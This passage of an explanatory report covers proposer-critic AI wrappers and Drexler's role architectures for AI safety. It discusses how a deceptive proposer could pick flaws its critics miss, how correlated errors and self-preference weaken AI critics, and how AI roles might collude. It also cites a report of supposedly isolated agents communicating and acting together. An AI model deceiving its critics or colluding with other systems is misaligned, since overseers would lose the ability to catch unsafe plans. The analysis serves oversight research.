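| Claude writes the report alone | Whether Claude is more useful as the writer |
| Claude drafts and GPT reviews | Whether the order matters |

Microsoft could run these comparisons fairly easily, because Researcher already works with both companies' models. The tasks should be new and private, and the judges should include models from companies that supplied neither the writer nor the reviewer.

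Subject experts should also check a sample of claims from before and after the review against the cited sources, without knowing which version they are reading. This would show how often the review fixes errors and how often it introduces them, which can't be seen from an overall score. It would also catch mistakes outside the scoring criteria, including any citation that Claude attached to the wrong claim.

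The test wouldn't need an unusually large number of tasks. With 100 tasks, Wu and colleagues could estimate the difference between their wrapper and Claude to within about 1.2 points. If Microsoft's comparisons varied by a similar amount, 100 tasks would be enough to distinguish a real 3-point gain from no gain.

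## Separate roles as a safety design: Drexler's role architectures

The critics in the earlier sections are meant to improve answers. Eric Drexler, an Oxford researcher best known for his early work on nanotechnology, has proposed a similar division of work so that people can use very capable AI systems on important projects without having to trust any one of them.

### Roles instead of a single agent

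Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* describes an "open agency", in which separate roles handle planning and action. Generative models propose several plans in response to a prompt, critics help to select one, and other agents carry it out in small steps. Drexler contrasts this with the unitary agent imagined in much of the older safety literature, a single system with its own goals that both makes plans and carries them out. People might have only one chance to set that agent's goals, and would then face a powerful and possibly deceptive opponent.

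*AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler's 2025 restatement, assigns the work as follows:

| Role | Who fills it |
|---|---|
| Proposing plans | Generative models that compete to write plans and critiques |
| Choosing a plan | People, with advice from AI systems that compete to find problems |
| Carrying it out | Specialised agents with limited tasks, budgets and deadlines |
| Overseeing it | AI systems that monitor progress and report to people, who can change the plan |

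The design is for projects such as building a factory or developing a drug, which already take many people with different skills. Drexler accepts that a single agent may work well for quick, narrow tasks such as driving a car.

The separation should also ease several standard safety problems. A model that takes its goals from a prompt has less reason to defend them against change. Other components have to act on the plan, so the proposer must write it out, and people can reject a plan that comes with a poor explanation. A task with a budget and a deadline gives an agent less reason to seek power than an open-ended goal does.

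In 2023, Drexler set out how "role architectures" could use language models that usually do roughly what people intend but occasionally make serious mistakes. A model with one role receives a narrower range of inputs than a public chatbot and can take fewer actions, so its developers have less to get right. It also remembers nothing between tasks unless the designer adds a memory, which people should be able to read and audit. One way to build such a system is with wrapper software that has models play opposing roles, such as proposer and critic.

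Reliability is supposed to come from checking each step and limiting how much harm one mistake can do. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each with a 5% chance of a serious mistake. The chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If a critic catches 80% of the mistakes before anyone acts on them, the chance falls to 1% for each step and about 10% for the whole plan. Carrying out the plan in stages then gives people a chance to catch remaining mistakes before the next stage builds on them.

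One model could fill every role. Drexler writes that "division of labor does not imply division of competence", and a new role may need only a new prompt. However, a weakness in a model that fills several roles may affect all of them at once.

### Mistakes and deliberate deception

Drexler relies on critics to catch both honest mistakes and deliberate deception by the proposer. A critic's success with honest mistakes doesn't show that it can catch deception. If a critic catches 80% of the faults in a test, it should catch about 80% of similar faults in use, but a deceptive proposer may choose a fault that the critic would miss.

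Suppose there are 10,000 ways to hide a flaw in a plan, and each of five critics independently misses 20% of them. All five critics would miss about 0.03% of them (0.2^5), or about three. A proposer that couldn't predict what the critics miss would succeed only about 0.03% of the time, but one that could would use one of those three and succeed every time.

Adding more critics therefore helps against deception mainly when the proposer can't predict what they will miss. For unintentional mistakes, it makes no difference whether the proposer can predict this.

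Most of the evidence in the earlier sections concerns honest mistakes. The bugs planted for CriticGPT to find and the debaters assigned to argue for a wrong answer came closer to deception, but neither case involved a model that deceived for its own reasons and knew the critic's weaknesses.

A loop of review and revision can also hide errors from reviewers without any intention to deceive. In Google DeepMind's co-mathematician, agents rewrote faulty proofs until the reviewers no longer noticed the errors.

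### Objections to the proposal

Several readers of the open-agency proposal objected that good components don't guarantee a good system. Companies made up of decent people can still do harm, and parts of an agency might compete for larger budgets whether or not this served the agency's purpose. Companies and governments can also be hard to redirect, even though no single person controls their goals. A designer would therefore have to test the whole system as well as each role.

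Another objection was that the comparison was unfair to single agents, because a developer can also give one a deadline and a budget and require it to write out its plan. The same reader argued that a written plan isn't enough in either design, because people would need to examine the model's internal activity for signs that the plan was deceptive.

Drexler puts less weight on seeing how a plan came about than on whether it calls for concrete actions and comes with an explanation that survives scrutiny. In reply to a related worry, that models might communicate in ways people can't follow, he accepted that people may not understand every message between the models that draft and test a plan. Judging plans this way is a reasonable way to catch mistakes, but it is weaker against deception, because a dangerous plan could come with a convincing explanation.

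A third objection was that choosing among many proposals conveys little information about what people want. Picking one of 16 plans conveys only four bits, since 16 is 2^4. Even picking one of four billion would convey only about 32 bits, or four bytes, while a detailed plan contains thousands of bytes. The reader suggested comparing two plans at a time and using the preference to produce the next two, so that information builds up over many rounds. A written criticism can convey far more than a choice, which is a good reason for a wrapper to revise plans as well as select them.

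People may also be too slow to choose every plan, especially if the system has to respond to a hostile AI. Another reader replied that AI systems could do much of the evaluation by predicting what people would prefer, and guessed that using many models this way would take 10 to 20 times as much hardware. But as these evaluators replace people, safety depends more on whether they share the proposer's faults.

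Critics of the wider approach say that splitting up the work may only move the danger, because if one role needs a generally intelligent system, that system could pose all the problems of a unitary agent. Drexler answers that he never assumed the components would have limited intelligence. His argument depends on whether capable components can be kept from colluding.

Agents have also become more common since Drexler wrote. He described language models as having no lasting goals or memory by default, but noted that developers could easily add them. Anthropic's harness mixes the two designs, because its generator can make many decisions during a long build, and no other role reviews them until the generator has finished.

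### Do different models make different mistakes?

A critic can make up for an unreliable proposer only if it detects the proposer's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time.

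Models made more similar errors when they shared a developer or an architecture. But larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither. A critic from another company may therefore still make the same mistakes as the model it reviews.

Suppose that a wrapper's critic answers each question itself and approves the draft if the two answers match. The proposer and critic are each right 80% of the time, and each question has four options. If their errors are unrelated, the critic also gets 20% of the proposer's failed questions wrong, and gives the same wrong answer a third of those times. It therefore approves about 7% of the wrong drafts. If their errors are related, and the critic gets half of the proposer's failed questions wrong and gives the same wrong answer 60% of those times, it approves 30% of the wrong drafts, even though each model is still right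 80% of the time overall.

Measuring similarity takes some care, because two accurate models agree often just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models pick the same option, averaged over the questions and using the probabilities that each model gives to the options. Expected agreement is what two models with the same accuracies would reach if their errors were unrelated. With accuracies *a* and *b* and *k* options per question, it is

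ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/(k − 1)

If two models are each 90% accurate on four-option questions, their expected agreement is 0.81 + 0.01/3, or about 0.813. If they actually agree 87% of the time, their CAPA is 0.057/0.187, or about 0.30. A score of 0 means they agree no more than their accuracies predict, and 1 means they always agree.

Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. This is a problem for Drexler's design, which is meant to work with very capable systems. People would find those systems the hardest to check, and would depend most on AI critics to do it.

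However, benchmarks may exaggerate the trend. If the answer key is wrong, several strong models can give the same correct answer and all be marked wrong. As a model improves, such questions make up a larger share of its apparent errors. Epoch AI's review of FrontierMath showed that faulty questions can be common. Both studies also predate the leading models of 2026, so a designer should measure the models in use.

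### What a second checker adds

Correlation between two critics matters in the same way as correlation between a critic and the proposer. Suppose a critic misses 20% of wrong drafts, and a second critic with the same miss rate reads whatever the first approves. If *m* is the miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the second critic catches this share of the wrong drafts that the first let through:

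(1 − m)(1 − ρ)

With 1,000 wrong drafts, the first critic lets 200 through. The results of the second check are:

| Correlation between misses | Caught by the second critic | Still undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 40 |
| 0.25 | 120 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 120 |
| 0.75 | 40 | 160 |
| 1 | 0 | 200 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second critic catches half as many of the 200 wrong drafts the first critic missed as it would if their misses were unrelated. A weaker critic could then be the better choice. One that misses 40% of wrong drafts, independently of the first critic, would leave 80 of the 200 undetected, compared with 120 for the stronger critic.

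When the wrapper requires both critics to approve, making them more independent also makes them reject more correct drafts. If each rejects 10% of correct drafts, together they reject 19% when those mistakes are independent. With a correlation of 0.5 they reject 14.5%, because they more often reject the same drafts. Repeated checks of mathematical proofs involve the same trade-off.

### Preferring familiar text

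A critic may also rate a draft too highly because it resembles the critic's own writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that models could often tell their own summaries from those by people or other models. When the researchers trained models to be better or worse at this, the models that recognised their own text more reliably also favoured it more.

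Goel and colleagues found a broader effect, in which model judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The effect remained after allowing for differences in accuracy, which could otherwise make a judge seem biased when it was only giving better answers higher scores. So removing the author's name from a draft won't necessarily make the critic neutral, and neither will choosing a critic from another company if the two models are very similar.

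### Should the critic come from another family?

Nath, Kumar and Lall (2026), in *Prompt Codebooks*, compared critics from the same and different model families. Their method writes prompts for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It keeps a list of 16 short instructions, picks four for each question and combines them into a prompt. During training, a critic compares the model's answer with the correct one and suggests changes to the instructions and to how the system selects and combines them. After training, the system runs without the critic.

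These are the average scores on six benchmarks, which include mathematics, fact-checking and following instructions:

| Critic used in training | Score |
|---|---|
| Same Llama model, with its criteria updated during training | 49.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, from a different family | 46.6 |
| Same Llama model, with fixed criteria | 45.0 |
| Smaller Llama model, 3 billion parameters | 39.9 |
| No critic or prompt training | 35.5 |

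The critic from a different family beat the fixed critic on all six benchmarks, but its family may not be the reason. Nath and colleagues describe the Qwen critic as adaptive, so its 1.6-point lead could come from updating its criteria. Qwen3-8B is also a stronger model. Without any prompt training, it scored 45.2 on the same benchmarks, compared with Llama's 35.5. Even so, the Qwen critic did worse than the Llama critic that updated its criteria.

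The critics could also see the correct answers, so they only had to work out why an answer was wrong, not whether it was. This avoids much of the difficulty that correlated errors would cause in an ordinary wrapper. The clearest result is that the critic's ability mattered. Performance fell by 9.5 points when the smaller model replaced the updated Llama critic, although the system still did better than with no training.

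Other experiments also suggest that using a critic from a different model family does not guarantee better criticism. GPT-5.5's reviews made Claude's programs worse, and teams of mixed models that debated still scored lower than a vote. A weaker critic from the same family helped a stronger model on some tasks.

A designer should therefore choose the critic's model family by testing. One way is to collect drafts whose correctness is known, run each candidate critic on them, and record which wrong drafts it catches and which right ones it rejects. If the wrapper already has a critic, the most useful addition is one that catches the wrong drafts the existing critic misses. When two candidates do about equally well, it is sensible to choose the one from a different developer than the proposer's, because a fault in one company's training is then less likely to affect both roles.

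### Could the roles collude?

Collusion is a different problem from shared mistakes. Here the critic notices that a plan is deceptive but approves it anyway, because the proposer and critic both benefit. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued against the common assumption that highly intelligent systems would inevitably do this. The argument, which *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* reprints, lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder:

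| Easier | Harder |
|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems |
| Partial cooperation is enough | One defector can spoil it |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and opposed goals |
| Free communication | Limited channels |
| Repeated decisions that others can see | Single decisions that others can't easily see |
| Shared knowledge of the situation | Little shared knowledge of it |

The conditions on the right are often useful for other reasons. For example, several competing proposers and critics can give better answers, and limiting the links between components makes a system easier to understand.

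The number of systems matters because a single honest warning could expose the deception. If each critic has a 90% chance of going along with it and they decide independently, ten critics all stay silent about 35% of the time, and fifty do so about 0.5% of the time. If all fifty are copies that make the same decision, the chance stays at 90%. Resisting collusion therefore depends on having diverse critics, just as catching mistakes does.

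Most wrappers in the earlier sections don't meet these conditions, because their designers wanted better results and had no reason to guard against collusion. Self-Refine and Co-Scientist, for example, each run every role on a single model. Microsoft's Critique comes closer because it uses models from two companies, but it has only one reviewer.

The main counterargument is that very capable systems would cooperate if all of them could gain from it. Even systems with different goals might each gain more from a share of control than from remaining under human restrictions. They might also predict one another's choices much better than people could, which would help them reach an agreement that people couldn't join or anticipate. Giving two systems exactly opposite goals would remove the gains from cooperating, but developers can't yet set a model's goals that precisely. Rewarding a critic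 for finding faults makes it an opponent only within the task, and its other goals remain unknown.

Drexler replies that this shows only that some groups of systems might collude, which doesn't refute his claim that designers can build some groups that won't. He agrees that designers must sometimes treat copies of a model as one source of information. He also presents separate roles as an addition to making each model more trustworthy. His reply rebuts the view that collusion is inevitable, but it doesn't establish whether a particular system is safe. That would be hard to test, because systems that colluded well would look like systems that agreed honestly.

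An intermediate view is that collusion is avoidable in a large, carefully designed group, but that two unrestricted systems become more likely to collude as they grow more capable. On this view, an ordinary proposer-critic pair offers little protection against collusion, even if it is good at catching mistakes.

Some of Drexler's conditions can also fail in practice. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had communicated and acted together. A designer therefore has to check that the limits on communication hold while the system runs.

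Relying on a single defector also makes false alarms a bigger problem, because someone has to investigate every warning. If each critic wrongly objects to 5% of honest plans, and their errors are independent, ten critics will raise at least one false alarm on about 40% of honest plans, and fifty critics on about 92%. If people routinely dismiss these warnings, they may also dismiss the one honest warning about a deceptive plan.
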